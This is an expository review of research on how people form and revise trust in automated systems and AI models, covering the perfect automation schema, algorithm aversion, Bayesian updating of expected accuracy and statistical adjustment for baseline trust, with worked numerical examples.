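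How far a person's expectation would drop after one error shows how firmly they hold it. Someone who expects 70% accuracy and would drop only to 64% is behaving as if they had already seen about 10 answers, 7 of them correct, because 7 out of 11 is 64%. Someone who also expects 70% but would drop to 56% is behaving as if they had seen only about 4 answers.

Asking people how many errors they expect does not replace the trust questions, because it covers only competence. A person may expect a chatbot to get every fact right and still suspect it of trying to sell them something.

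### The expectation that machines do not err

The *perfect automation schema* is the expectation that machines do not make mistakes. According to *Calibrating workers’ trust in intelligent automated systems*, people commonly hold this expectation when they have neither seen a machine at work nor heard anything about its abilities. The theory built on it predicts that trust in a machine will start higher than trust in a human adviser, fall further after an error and end up lower. The explanation is that people know humans make mistakes and so forgive a human adviser, but an error by a machine contradicts what they believed about it.

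The theory draws heavily on experiments at Cameron University in Oklahoma. In 2002, Dzindolet, Pierce and colleagues reported three experiments in which nearly 275 students did a visual detection task with automated or human help. Before working with the aids, the students expected the automated aid to perform better than the human one.

A year later, *The role of trust in automation reliance* (Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues, 2003) described three more studies, in which students looked at slides of terrain and decided whether each contained a camouflaged soldier. At first, they considered the automated aid trustworthy. After seeing it make errors, they distrusted even aids that performed well. Students who learned why the aid might err trusted and relied on it more, even when that trust was unwarranted, so the explanation raised trust without improving calibration.

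Feedback on performance worked better. According to the summary in *Trusted Autonomy and Cognitive Cyber Symbiosis*, students stopped neglecting a superior aid when they received continuous feedback comparing its performance with their own, even without seeing its individual decisions.

Anyone who expected perfection should expect less after an error, so a fall in trust is not in itself a bias. The important question is how far trust should fall. Suppose someone expects a machine to be right 95% of the time and a person 75%, and holds both expectations as firmly as if they had seen 10 answers from each. After one error, the expectation for the machine should drop to 9.5 ÷ 11, or 86%, and for the person to 7.5 ÷ 11, or 68%. The higher expectation falls further, by about 9 points compared with 7, but the machine stays well ahead.

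Now suppose instead that the person expects 95% accuracy because they think there is a 90% chance that the machine is perfect and a 10% chance that it is broken and right only half the time. The average is still .90 × 100 + .10 × 50, or 95%. A perfect machine never errs, so a single error proves that this one is broken, and the person's expectation should drop from 95% to 50%. Their trust in the machine is now lower than their trust in the human, as the theory predicts, even though they reasoned correctly from what they believed.

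So a high expectation makes trust collapse only if the person also thinks of machines as either working or broken. This would explain why learning that an aid might err kept trust from falling in the 2003 studies. It also fits research on automated driving. *The more you know* (Kraus et al., 2019) found that trust dipped after malfunctions and recovered during error-free driving, but that clear information about the system beforehand, including its possible limitations, could prevent the dip.

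### Whether trust in machines falls further

Testing the theory requires a comparison with a human who makes the same error. Three online experiments in 2020 and 2021, with a total of 823 participants, made this comparison for AI, using loan applications, simulated X-rays and containers at an imaginary chemical plant. Each participant judged ten cases with help from an AI, a conventional decision support system or an experienced colleague. The recommendations were the same whichever helper gave them, and all participants were told beforehand that their helper was right more than 90% of the time. Half of the participants received only correct recommendations. For the other half, the seventh recommendation was obviously wrong, such as approving a full loan for somebody with no job and large debts.

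Afterwards, participants rated their trust from 0 to 100 and estimated how often their helper was right.

| | Trust in colleague | Trust in AI | Trust in decision support system | Estimated accuracy, all helpers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loans | 84.7 | 76.4 | 78.3 | 84.7% |
| X-rays | 82.6 | 65.7 | 69.6 | 77.0% |
| Chemical plant | 78.8 | 66.8 | 67.1 | 74.6% |

Trust in the colleague was higher than trust in the AI in all three experiments. The error lowered trust, although in the loan experiment the drop was only from 81.5 to 77.7 and narrowly missed statistical significance. The error did not lower trust in the AI more than it lowered trust in the colleague.

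The loan experiment also shows that people can be right about the difference between helpers but wrong about how accurate each one is. Participants' estimates of accuracy did not differ significantly between the three helpers, whose true accuracy was identical. But participants who saw only correct recommendations estimated their helper's accuracy at 86.4% on average, when it was 100%. Those who saw one error in ten estimated 82.7%, when it was 90%. Both groups undertrusted their helpers, though the group that saw an error was closer to the true figure.

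The same experiment shows why a trust rating can't be used as a measure of expected accuracy. Participants thought the AI and the colleague were right about equally often, yet rated their trust in the colleague 8 points higher. But when they imagined applying for the loan themselves, they were more willing to be judged by the AI (3.68 out of 7) than by a human (2.79), perhaps because they expected the AI to be less biased.

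These experiments are weaker evidence about the perfect automation schema than they seem. The schema concerns what people assume when they know nothing about a machine, but these participants had already seen three correct examples and an accuracy figure. They also gave no estimate before the task, so nobody knows whether they expected perfection. Each combination of helper and error had 50 participants or fewer, so the experiments could have missed a modest difference in how far trust fell. The researchers also excluded 77 people who had followed the wrong recommendation exactly, about a sixth of those who received it. Some of them may have been especially trusting rather than inattentive.

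The choice of human may explain much of the conflict with earlier work, which usually used a human helper who was not an expert. Rieger, Kugler and colleagues tested this in *The (Im)perfect Automation Schema* by describing the helper in the X-ray task as an AI, a human expert or a human novice. Participants trusted the expert most, the novice least and the AI in between, and their estimates of accuracy followed the same order. Here each participant received perfect help, then help with errors, then perfect help again, so the researchers could follow how the same person's trust fell and recovered. Again, participants forgave all three helpers equally.

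In *Imperfect Automation Schema*, Rieger, Manzey and colleagues named the opposite pattern, in which trust in AI starts and stays lower than trust in a human expert, but an error affects both in the same way.

Studies of other kinds of error are consistent with this. In *Trust in hybrid human‐automated decision‐support* (Kares, 2023), some participants saw a preselection of job candidates who were mostly men, which suggested unfair bias. Participants trusted fully automated support less than human support overall, but their reaction to the apparent bias did not depend on its source. In a laboratory study of a building task, participants trusted a human teammate more than a robot at the start, and their trust in the human fell more sharply after a mistake. The schema predicts a sharper fall for machines, but the result fits the simple calculation above, in which trust that starts higher can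 fall further.

Trust can fall below its starting level. In *The Effect of eHMI Malfunctions on Younger and Elderly Pedestrians’ Trust*, a study of the signals that automated vehicles show to pedestrians, average trust was 4.75 before participants had used the signals, rose to 5.32 after they had seen them work, and fell to 4.04 after malfunctions. The final drop was 1.28 points from the peak but only 0.71 from the baseline. Without the baseline measurement, the study would have reported only the larger figure, which includes trust that participants had gained just minutes earlier. The study had no human giving the same wrong signals, so it can't show that people judge machines more harshly than humans.

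Errors usually affect trust more than successes do. *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021) found this among 75 people who had automated help with a memory task. This doesn't show bias either, because anyone with high expectations should respond this way. If someone expects 90% accuracy, again as firmly as if they had seen 10 answers, a correct answer should raise that figure by 0.9 percentage points and a wrong one should lower it by 8.2.

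High expectations can therefore make trust fall further, but the newer experiments show little sign that people punish machines in particular. The theory may still hold for people who know nothing about a system and assume it is perfect, though such people must be increasingly rare in the case of AI chatbots.

### Algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation

Two well-known findings about advice seem to contradict each other. *Algorithm aversion* is people's reluctance to use an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even when it does better than a human. Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey introduced the term in 2015. *Algorithm appreciation*, which Jennifer Logg and colleagues described in 2019, is people's tendency to follow advice more closely when they are told it comes from an algorithm rather than a person.

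The findings on algorithm appreciation and algorithm aversion are compatible if people start with high expectations of algorithms. In the basic appreciation experiments, participants had not seen the algorithm perform, so they relied on what they already believed about algorithms. In the aversion experiments, they had watched it fail. It also matters who the human is, since people may prefer an algorithm to a stranger but an expert to an algorithm.

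Neither tendency is a calibration error in itself. Ben, who expects 60% from the AI and 45% from the human, would show appreciation by following the AI's advice more readily, even though he undertrusts the AI by 15 points. People may also neglect good advice regardless of who gives it. In *Attitudinal predictors of relative reliance on human vs. automated advisors*, Merritt, Sinha and colleagues gave participants advice from an automated aid and a supposed human at the same time, and found that participants made too little use of both.

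### How expectations change during use

Most of these experiments measured trust in general terms or only after the task. Biswas and colleagues asked participants what accuracy they expected before each of the three tasks and again after every answer. Their measurements show what people expected at the start and how they changed those expectations as they learned.

These starting expectations were about 8 percentage points higher for each additional point of propensity to trust automation, and 7.3 percentage points higher after adjusting for AI literacy and how much participants enjoy thinking. People with higher AI literacy also expected more, by 2.3 percentage points for each point on the questionnaire. Knowing about AI did not simply make people more sceptical, but these results do not show that it made them better calibrated.

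A higher propensity to trust makes calibration worse with a poor system and better with a good one, so the effect of propensity also doesn't show that trusting people overtrust AI. The AI's accuracy was 30% on grammar, 60% on travel and 90% on pictures. Suppose a typical participant expects 65% on every task, and a more trusting one expects 73%. The more trusting participant's error is larger on grammar (43 points rather than 35) and travel (13 rather than 5), but smaller on pictures (17 rather than 25).

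Participants saw the correct answer after each problem, so they could learn how good the AI was. They changed their expectations in the right direction, but only about half as much as they should have under *Bayes' rule*, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence. To apply the rule, the researchers estimated how firmly each participant held their expectation, using the questions about what they would think after a correct or a wrong answer.

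For example, someone might expect an AI to get 70% of grammar questions right, as firmly as if they had already seen it get 7 out of 10 right. If they then see it get 3 out of 10 right, the combined total is 10 out of 20, so they should now expect 50%. If they moved only half as far, they would expect 60%, twice the AI's true accuracy of 30%.

Some of the shortfall may come from random error in the answers that were kept, which would make people seem less responsive than they were. The hypothetical questions are hard, and only 3,430 changes in expectation from the 7,200 trials passed the strictest quality checks. Looser checks, which kept up to 6,560 changes, gave almost the same result (.47 to .49 of the expected change, compared with .52 under the strictest checks). The finding therefore does not depend on who was left out, but random error could still affect it.

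These participants seem to have revised their view of the AI gradually, which is hard to reconcile with a collapse in trust after the first mistake. However, the analysis combined correct and wrong answers, and there was no human adviser for comparison.

Expectations also carried over from one task to the next. When someone's expectation was 10 points higher at the end of one task, it was about 3 points higher at the start of the next (about 4 in a simpler analysis). Biswas and colleagues call this a departure from rationality because the tasks were unrelated, which seems too strict. A participant who has just seen an AI fail at grammar has some reason to doubt it on travel, since all they know is that it is the same AI. The carryover misled participants here because the researchers had set the accuracy for each task separately.

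People may also find it natural to think of AI as one thing. *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI* (2026) describes earlier experiments in which participants saw AI agents as a single intelligence, even when the evidence suggested otherwise. A study that asks participants what errors they expect should therefore ask about each task separately, before the first task begins.

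### Expected and actual accuracy of language models

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), led by Mark Steyvers of the University of California, Irvine, is the best-known comparison of belief and accuracy for language models. Participants saw a model's answers and explanations for multiple-choice and short-answer questions and judged how likely each answer was to be correct. The researchers compared these judgments with the model's own confidence.

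The researchers measured calibration using the *expected calibration error*. They grouped answers by confidence and compared each group's average confidence with its share of correct answers. Suppose a participant gives 60 answers a 90% chance of being right, and 70% of them are right. The participant gives another 40 answers a 60% chance, and 55% of those are right. The errors are 20 and 5 percentage points, and their average, weighted by the number of answers, is 0.60 × 20 + 0.40 × 5 = 14 points.

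The error was much larger for people than for the models. On the multiple-choice questions, this was mainly because people overestimated the models' accuracy. UC Irvine (2025) calls the difference between human and model calibration the "calibration gap" and distinguishes it from a "discrimination gap", which concerns how well people can tell correct answers from incorrect ones. According to Steyvers, models can narrow both gaps by conveying their uncertainty in their explanations.

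This result does not show that people generally overtrust AI. In the loan, X-ray and chemical plant experiments, participants underestimated helpers that were right 90 to 100% of the time. In the experiment with "Over 21" recommendations, average estimates were slightly too low for an AI that was right 73% of the time. Anyone who expects every AI to be right about 80% of the time will undertrust one that is right 95% of the time and overtrust one that is right 60%. A study of one system at one level of accuracy can't distinguish this habit from a general tendency to overtrust or undertrust AI.

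The direction of the error can also change as models improve. Someone who expects a model to be right 85% of the time overtrusts it by 10 points if it is right 75% of the time. If its successor is right 92% of the time and their expectation stays the same, they undertrust it by 7 points. The models that Steyvers and colleagues tested are more than two years old, so the results are poor evidence about how well people judge current models.

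The participants in that study also gave their judgments after reading the answers, so the results don't show whether they overestimated the models from the start or found the explanations too convincing. Asking participants beforehand how many errors they expect would separate these two possibilities. Suppose they expect a model to get 70% of the questions right, but after reading its answers, they rate them as 85% likely to be correct on average. If the model's true accuracy is 75%, they undertrusted it by 5 percentage points at first, and the answers and explanations led them to overtrust it by 10.

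## How well baseline trust predicts later trust and reliance

Baseline trust predicts people's first impressions of a system better than it predicts their opinions after long use. It also predicts how people rate a system better than it predicts whether they rely on it. Simple arithmetic explains much of both patterns, but many of the experiments behind them are too small to show how strong the patterns are.

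### First impressions

In *Not All Trust Is Created Equal* (2008), Merritt and Ilgen had 255 students search X-ray images of luggage for weapons with the help of an automated aid. The students answered the same six questions about trust before and after using the aid. Their early answers reflected a general disposition to trust, while their later answers reflected their experience with this particular aid. The two scores also related differently to the other variables in the study, so asking the same questions before and after a task may not measure the same thing.

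Students who worked with identical aids also perceived them differently, depending partly on their personalities. These perceptions explained 52% of the variation in trust beyond what the aid's actual characteristics explained. A student's perceptions include everything they noticed during the task as well as what they believed beforehand, so the 52% does not measure the influence of baseline trust. Judging an aid to be dependable is also very close to trusting it, so we would expect the two ratings to overlap substantially.

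*Do you still trust me?* (Gibson, Alarcon and colleagues, 2020) reports that in Merritt and Ilgen's study, baseline trust influenced how trustworthy the aid seemed before people used it, but not after extended use. *Trusting Robocop*, a study of an autonomous security robot, summarises the wider research similarly, saying that baseline trust has its strongest effect when people have little other information to go on.

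Even people's answers about machines in general can change within a session. In *Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners* (2025), participants rated their agreement with six statements about their propensity to trust machines, at the start and again after using each of two planning programs. A conventional solver always gave correct plans, and a language model gave correct plans half the time. Participants agreed more with two of the six statements after using the solver than at the start. They agreed less with three of the six after using the language model than after using the solver.

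Miller, Kraus and colleagues (2021), in *More Than a Feeling*, studied how people's propensity to trust automation relates to their initial trust in a robot. A humanoid household robot approached each participant twice, and participants rated how anxious they felt and how much they trusted it. Propensity to trust automation, trust before the interaction and trust during it were related but distinct. Anxiety seemed to explain part of the link between propensity and initial trust. People more inclined to trust automation felt less anxious about the robot, and less anxious people trusted it more. But the researchers did not manipulate anxiety, and distrust of a robot could also cause it.

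### Why the influence of a baseline fades

A baseline can lose its influence even if nobody's disposition changes. Suppose two people are about to use an AI that gets 70% of its answers right. One expects it to be right 85% of the time and the other 55%. Each holds that expectation as firmly as if they had already seen 10 answers, so the first person in effect starts with 8.5 correct answers and the second with 5.5.

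They then see 40 real answers, 28 of them correct. The first person should expect (8.5 + 28) ÷ 50, or 73%, and the second (5.5 + 28) ÷ 50, or 67%. The difference has shrunk from 30 points to 6.

| Answers seen | First person expects | Second person expects | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 85% | 55% | 30 points |
| 10 | 77.5% | 62.5% | 15 points |
| 40 | 73% | 67% | 6 points |
| 90 | 71.5% | 68.5% | 3 points |

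If an expectation counts as *k* answers and people then see *n* real ones, the general formula is:

remaining difference = starting difference × *k* ÷ (*k* + *n*)

The difference fades more slowly when people hold their expectations more firmly. If each expectation counted as 40 answers instead of 10, the difference after 40 real answers would still be 15 points. It also fades more slowly if people learn less from each answer than they should under Bayes' rule. Biswas and colleagues found that people learned about half as much as they should, and at that rate the two people in the table would still be about 14 points apart after 40 answers.

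Differences between people can shrink without weakening the correlation. If everyone saw the same 40 answers and learned from them in the same way, the people who started highest would still be highest, and everyone's baselines would correlate perfectly with their later expectations. In practice, the correlation falls because other differences between people, such as their mood or which answers they saw, do not shrink along with the baseline differences.

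For example, suppose the standard deviation of a group's initial expectations is 15 points, and it shrinks to 3 after 40 answers. If unrelated influences add variation with a standard deviation of 6 points to reported trust both before and after the answers, the correlation between people's initial expectations and the trust they report falls from .93 to .45. Studies should therefore report how many points later trust differs for each one-point difference in baseline trust, as well as the correlation.

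All of this assumes that people find out whether the answers were right. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when they don't. Participants answered 30 questions on topics such as physics and probability, then discussed five of them with a language model. The researchers had instructed the model to argue for the right answer every time, half the time or never. Other students had got only 47% of these two-choice questions right, so participants could not easily judge the advice themselves.

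When participants were told the correct answer after each conversation, they learned to distinguish good advice from bad. The consistently helpful model persuaded them 67% of the time and the consistently unhelpful one 21%. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, so giving bad advice did not make the unhelpful model less persuasive than the helpful one. Reliance started high and fell only when participants saw evidence of mistakes.

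In the formula, 40 answers of unknown quality count as zero, so the original 30-point difference may not shrink at all. Someone who asks a chatbot whether to repair or replace a boiler, for example, will rarely find out what the other choice would have cost. Baseline trust may therefore matter for longer in everyday use than in experiments with quick feedback. Jones and colleagues could not test this directly because they asked about trust only at the end.

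The fourth experiment compared language models with human advisers, and participants followed the models more often (83% versus 65%). The human advisers were other participants, so this is weak evidence of how people would treat an expert. A good track record also helped the models more than it helped the humans, which suggests that how quickly a baseline fades could depend on who gives the advice.

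### After a broken promise

Baseline trust might affect how sharply people revise their trust after an error. Gibson and colleagues tested this with 49 students, who played a lending game with either a human partner or the robot NAO. Each student started with $50 and lent some of it to the partner in each of six rounds. The partner promised to return the loan and half of the earnings, then ran through a virtual maze collecting boxes to earn more money. Students watched the run but could not see how much the partner earned.

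The partner kept the promise for three rounds, returned too little in the fourth and fifth, and kept it again in the sixth. The researchers had recorded everything in advance, so the human and the robot behaved identically. After each round, students rated their trust on 11 items from the Jian scale, reworded to refer to "the runner".

Average trust rose from about 4.9 after the first round to 5.5 after the third. It fell to 4.4 after the first broken promise and 4.0 after the second. The researchers left out the sixth round because the statistical model that included it did not work, so the experiment does not show whether baseline trust helps people recover trust.

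The students had filled in four questionnaires: Mayer and Davis's propensity scale, a personality measure of trust in others, and measures of distrust and suspicion. All four were about trust in people, even for students whose partner was a robot. Only Mayer and Davis's scale predicted how far trust fell. Each additional point on it predicted a fall 0.54 points smaller, so someone a point above average would lose about 0.5 points of trust instead of 1.1. The scale did not predict how much students trusted their partner after the first round.

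This result reverses the usual pattern, in which baseline trust matters at the start and matters less later. It also differs from what simple updating predicts if people differ only in how much they expect, since a higher expectation should fall slightly further after a failure. The result would make sense if people who trust more also hold their expectations more firmly, because a single broken promise would then change their minds less.

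However, the finding could easily be due to chance. The 95% interval for the 0.54 estimate runs from about 0.03 to 1.05. The researchers tested whether each of the four questionnaires predicted starting trust, the early rise and the later fall, which makes 12 tests. If the tests were independent and there were no real relationships, there would be a 46% chance of at least one significant result. The only other significant result was that suspicious students started with less trust, and the suspicion questionnaire had an internal consistency of just .38.

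Trust in the robot did not fall more than trust in the human, which agrees with the newer experiments on the perfect automation schema. But the researchers had described the robot as designed to protect itself, which gave students an explanation for its selfishness.

### From ratings to behaviour

Even someone who trusts a system may not use it if they expect to do better alone. In the updating example, one person starts out expecting the AI to be right 85% of the time, and the other expects 55%. If both put their own accuracy between those figures, only the first will use the AI. After 40 answers, they expect 73% and 67%, so their choices will differ only if they put their own accuracy within that narrower range. If both think they would get 80% right alone, neither will use the AI by then, despite their different baselines.

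Baseline trust also affects behaviour through several steps, and some of its influence is lost at each. For example, general trust in AI might correlate at .50 with the first impression of a system, which might correlate at .60 with trust after use, which might correlate at .30 with reliance. If baseline trust affects reliance only through these steps, the two will correlate at .50 × .60 × .30, or .09. A study would need about 970 participants to have an 80% chance of detecting that correlation.

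Most studies of actual behaviour are far smaller. In *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks* (Ranes, Vogl and Atchley, 2025), 17 US Army aviators handled four tasks at once in a computer simulation. They could hand any task to the automation at any time, and the software prompted them to do so when their performance slipped. Before the simulation, they answered six questions about their propensity to trust automation. They then completed the Jian scale after each of four five-minute trials.

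Propensity predicted the later trust ratings, but the result was barely significant (*p* = .047). Neither propensity nor the later ratings predicted how long aviators kept the automation on, whether they turned it on without a prompt, or whether they followed the prompts.

The type of task mattered much more. Aviators turned the automation on unprompted in 87% of cases when managing resources and 75% when tracking a target, but in only 37% when handling communications and 35% when monitoring the system. They were also more likely to follow a prompt when they rated their workload higher. The automation's accuracy, which was 70% in some trials and 90% in others, had no significant effect on how much they used it.

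Ranes and colleagues call this a gap between belief and behaviour. However, with 17 people, a correlation has to reach about .48 to be statistically significant, and a study of this size would detect a true correlation of .30 between propensity and reliance only about one time in five. Having four trials per aviator does not help much, because there are still only 17 propensity scores. The type of task had a large effect on what aviators did, but the experiment is too small to rule out an effect of their baseline trust.

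In *The Effect of Explanations on Trust in an Assistance System* (2021), 40 people used a public transport assistant in virtual reality. Their propensity to trust technology also predicted how much they said they trusted the assistant. Explanations raised trust as measured by the questionnaire but not as measured by behaviour. If 20 people received explanations and 20 did not, the study could reliably detect only a large difference in behaviour, of about 0.9 standard deviations or more.

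*Can I get a second opinion?*, a study of a medical screening task, likewise found that participants' characteristics predicted their attitudes but not whether they used the automation. Its questionnaires covered trust in people and propensity to trust. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) cites two earlier studies in which propensity to trust did not predict reliance on AI. Its own experiment therefore uses the trust participants reported at the end of one problem, a measure much closer to the decision, to predict whether they would switch to the AI's answer on the next.

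Some evidence links baseline trust to later trust and reliance. In Biswas and colleagues' experiment, people with a higher propensity to trust expected more of the AI, and people who expected more left more problems to it. Scholz and colleagues' questionnaire on technology added up to 17% to the explained variation in robot ratings and hypothetical trust games. Baseline trust probably has a small influence on behaviour, which studies of a few dozen people are usually too small to detect.

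### When a human and a machine disagree

In a 2016 experiment, Pearson, Welk and Mayhorn (*In Automation We Trust?*) had 126 students choose the safest of three routes for a military convoy. An automated map of past bomb sites and insurgent areas favoured one route. A human intelligence officer in a 30-second video recommended another.

Students who scored higher on a questionnaire about dispositional trust later trusted both the officer and the map more. A difference of one standard deviation in dispositional trust went with 0.50 standard deviations more trust in the officer and 0.33 more in the map. At least one of the questions was about people, which may be why the link with trust in the officer was stronger. Both results concern first impressions, since students received only one recommendation from each source.

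More trusting students trust both sources more, so dispositional trust does little to predict which one they will follow. If the two trust scores were comparable, an extra standard deviation of dispositional trust would raise trust in the officer by only 0.17 standard deviations more than trust in the other source. The difference between a student's baseline trust in the two sources would be a more suitable predictor. The students also chose a route, but the published analysis covers only their trust, so it does not show whether more trusting students were more likely to follow the officer.

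Merritt and colleagues studied reliance on simultaneous human and automated advice in an X-ray screening task. Among participants who took any advice, those who liked the aid more than the human came to rely on it relatively more during the first half of the task. Later, neither liking nor trusting one adviser more was significantly related to reliance. This pattern resembles baseline trust becoming less predictive over time, although liking a particular adviser is not the same as general trust. Many participants ignored both advisers, which also left fewer people in whom to detect a relationship.

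### The ChatGPT path models

Baseline trust seems to play a much larger role in two Swiss surveys. In *Propensity Matters* (2025), Karg, Ritz and Asprion surveyed 105 people, nearly all of them students, about ChatGPT. *Trust in AI Revisited* repeated the survey with 97 employees of a large bank. Both studies used a *path model*, which represents the supposed causes and effects as a chain and estimates the strength of each link.

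In this model, propensity affects trust in ChatGPT both directly and through three beliefs about it: that it performs well (performance), that it is understandable and predictable (process), and that its developers mean well (purpose). Trust then affects the intention to use ChatGPT. Each figure in the table shows how many standard deviations the second variable is expected to differ by when the first differs by one standard deviation and the other influences are held constant.

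| Link | Students | Bank employees |
|---|---|---|
| Propensity to performance | .55 | .56 |
| Propensity to process | .38 | .33 |
| Propensity to purpose | .25 | .35 |
| Propensity directly to trust | .26 | .34 |
| Performance to trust | .38 | .22 (not significant) |
| Process to trust | .13 (not significant) | .01 (not significant) |
| Purpose to trust | .21 | .30 |
| Trust to intention to use | .33 | .40 |

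The total association between propensity and trust, calculated by multiplying the links along each route and adding the results, is about .57 in both samples, even though the separate routes differ. Propensity is much more weakly associated with the intention to use ChatGPT, at about .19 (.57 × .33) among the students and .23 among the bank employees. Intending to use ChatGPT is also not the same as using it, and the bank employees did not use it for their work.

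Karg and colleagues also partly shaped the model to fit the first set of data. Their original version, which had no links from propensity to the three beliefs, fitted the students' answers badly, so they added those three links one at a time, guided by which changes would improve the fit. Changes chosen this way always improve the fit to the same data, so the model needs testing on new people. In the bank sample, the added links were again significant, but the model as a whole did not fit well by the usual standards.

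Even if the model had fit the data well, that would not have shown that propensity to trust causes trust in ChatGPT. Participants answered all the questions in one sitting on the same five-point scale, and some people give higher ratings than others whatever the question. If this habit accounted for 30% of the variation in each score, the two scores would correlate at .30 even if the attitudes were unrelated.

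Perceived performance could also influence propensity to trust. Someone who has had good results from ChatGPT for a year may agree that "automated systems generally work well" because ChatGPT is the automated system they know best. A correlation of .55 between propensity and perceived performance is equally compatible with either direction of influence. An interest in technology could also raise both scores.

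When researchers measure propensity to trust before people know a system, and trust in that system later, experience with the system cannot have shaped the baseline. An underlying interest in technology could still influence both measurements, and researchers cannot randomly assign people a disposition. Even a baseline measured a week earlier can therefore predict later trust without causing it.

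### Trials of persuasive conversations

Large trials of conversations with language models randomly assign people to a persuasive conversation or a control condition, so they can show whether the conversation has a larger effect on people who trust AI more. A characteristic that changes the size of an effect is called a *moderator*.

In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) recruited 2,190 Americans who believed in a conspiracy theory. Participants described the theory and their evidence for it, then rated their belief from 0 to 100. Some then discussed the theory for three rounds with the language model GPT-4 Turbo, which tried to talk them out of it. The control group discussed an unrelated topic with the same model. Everyone knew they were talking to an AI. Belief fell by 16.8 points more among those who discussed the theory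 than in the control group in the first study, and by 12.3 points more in the second. The effect in the first study had not faded two months later.

The researchers tested many possible moderators, including age, education, politics, and familiarity with generative AI. In an analysis that included them all, only trust in generative AI and trust in institutions consistently made a difference. People with more of either kind of trust changed their minds more.

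But distrust of AI did not prevent the effect. Costello and colleagues used a machine-learning method to estimate how the effect varied between people with different characteristics. For participants with minimal trust in AI, the estimated reduction in belief ranged from 6.7 to 13.6 points, with a median of 9.8. This median is well over half of the average effect in either study. A person can find an argument convincing, or recognise a fact they had overlooked, without trusting the chatbot. *Just the facts*, a follow-up with 1,297 people, varied key features of the conversations and found that the effect persisted under most of the changes.

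This study had over 2,000 participants, so it is better evidence that prior trust matters than the small studies of reliance. But the researchers randomly assigned the conversation, not the level of trust, so the result may arise because people who trust AI are also more open to correction in general. Changing one's mind after hearing evidence also differs from relying on a system whose answer one cannot check, which depends more on trust.

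Researchers can get closer to cause and effect by trying to change how wary people are of AI. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026), participants rated their general trust in AI, and about half, chosen at random, then saw a warning. All of them talked to a language model that tried to change their views, then rated their trust in AI again. As the title indicates, the intervention offered some protection against persuasion. But a warning might work by making people read more carefully, without lowering their trust.

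In a longer trial, *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), participants rated their trust in AI generally and in the assistant they were using every week before the persuasion began. Weekly ratings give a steadier baseline than a single rating. However, the researchers counted "not sure" as the midpoint of the scale, which treats people with no opinion as moderately trusting. The assistant then argued against participants' views on a universal basic income for eight weeks, with little effect on average. Such a small effect makes it hard, even in a large trial, to detect whether persuasion works differently on people with different levels of baseline trust.

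## Adjusting for baseline trust when judging a particular system

Even a baseline that doesn't predict later trust very well can change which of two systems comes out ahead. Suppose people rate their trust in the chatbot they use on a five-point scale, and chatbot X averages 4.0 while chatbot Y averages 3.7. Before they started, X's users had averaged 3.8 for general trust in AI and Y's users 3.2. X's higher score may be due to the chatbot itself or just to its users being more trusting from the start.

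A researcher can use the baseline in four ways, which answer different questions:

- As a *covariate*, a variable that the analysis holds constant, it helps to show which chatbot people trust more when they start out alike.
- As a moderator, it helps to show whom a design feature affects.
- As the starting point for a change score, it shows how far trust has moved.
- As a check on the groups, it shows whether X's and Y's users were comparable to begin with.

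### Three answers from the same numbers

Suppose that within each group, people who score one point higher on general trust in AI rate their chatbot 0.5 points higher on average (the *slope*). If the groups are equally large, the average baseline is 3.5. The baseline of X's users was 0.3 points above this average, which should add 0.3 × 0.5, or 0.15 points, to their rating of any chatbot. X's adjusted score is therefore 4.0 − 0.15, or 3.85. The baseline of Y's users was 0.3 points below the average, so Y's adjusted score is 3.7 + 0.15, which is also 3.85.

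A change score subtracts each group's baseline from its later rating instead.

| | X | Y | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust score | 4.0 | 3.7 | X by 0.3 |
| Score adjusted for baseline | 3.85 | 3.85 | Neither |
| Score minus baseline | +0.2 | +0.5 | Y by 0.3 |

All three answers come from one formula:

X's lead = 0.3 − *w* × 0.6

Here 0.3 is the difference in trust scores, 0.6 is the difference in baselines, and *w* is the share of the baseline difference that the analysis deducts. Comparing raw scores deducts none of it (*w* = 0), covariate adjustment deducts a share equal to the slope (*w* = 0.5), and comparing change scores deducts all of it (*w* = 1).

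The last row of the table compares a baseline for AI in general with a later score for one chatbot, so it does not strictly show change. But the same conflict can arise when people rate the same chatbot twice.

Statisticians call the conflict between the last two rows *Lord's paradox*, after Frederic Lord, who described it in 1967. Tennant, Tomova and colleagues retell his example in *Lord's 'paradox' explained* (2023). A university weighs its students in September and again in June, and neither the boys' average weight nor the girls' has changed. One statistician concludes that the year had no effect on either group. Another compares boys and girls who weighed the same in September and finds that the boys are heavier in June.

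Both can be right about the numbers. Suppose the boys average 72 kg and the girls 60 kg, and one boy and one girl each weigh 66 kg in September, so he is light for a boy and she is heavy for a girl. If each moves halfway back to their own group's average by June, he will weigh 69 kg and she will weigh 63 kg, even though neither average has changed. Similarly, a person whose general trust in AI starts at 3.5 is wary for a user of X but trusting for a user of Y.

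### When researchers assign people at random

If the researchers measured baseline trust and then randomly assigned people to X or Y, the adjusted answer is the best one, and people trust the two chatbots equally. The 0.6-point difference in baselines is then due to chance. People who start 0.6 points higher tend to end 0.3 points higher whichever chatbot they use, which accounts for all of X's lead in the raw scores. Comparing raw scores doesn't correct for the baseline difference at all, while comparing change scores subtracts the full 0.6 points, although only half of it carries over.

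Over many randomized studies, all three methods would give the same answer on average. The adjusted answer varies least from study to study, which is why methodologists prefer adjustment when groups are randomized, according to *Does Exercise Improve Cognitive Performance?*. If baseline and later ratings have the same spread and correlate at *r*, adjusting multiplies the random variation in the comparison by 1 − *r*², and using change scores multiplies it by 2 × (1 − *r*). With a correlation of .50, change scores do not reduce the variation, while adjusting reduces it by a quarter, so the study needs a quarter fewer participants.

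Van Breukelen (2026), in *Correcting for a Baseline Difference in Group Comparisons on a Binary Outcome*, adds that adjustment is also the right method when researchers assign people to groups according to their baseline, for example by giving Y mostly to people with low trust in AI. In both designs, researchers form the groups after measuring the baseline, so group membership cannot have affected it.

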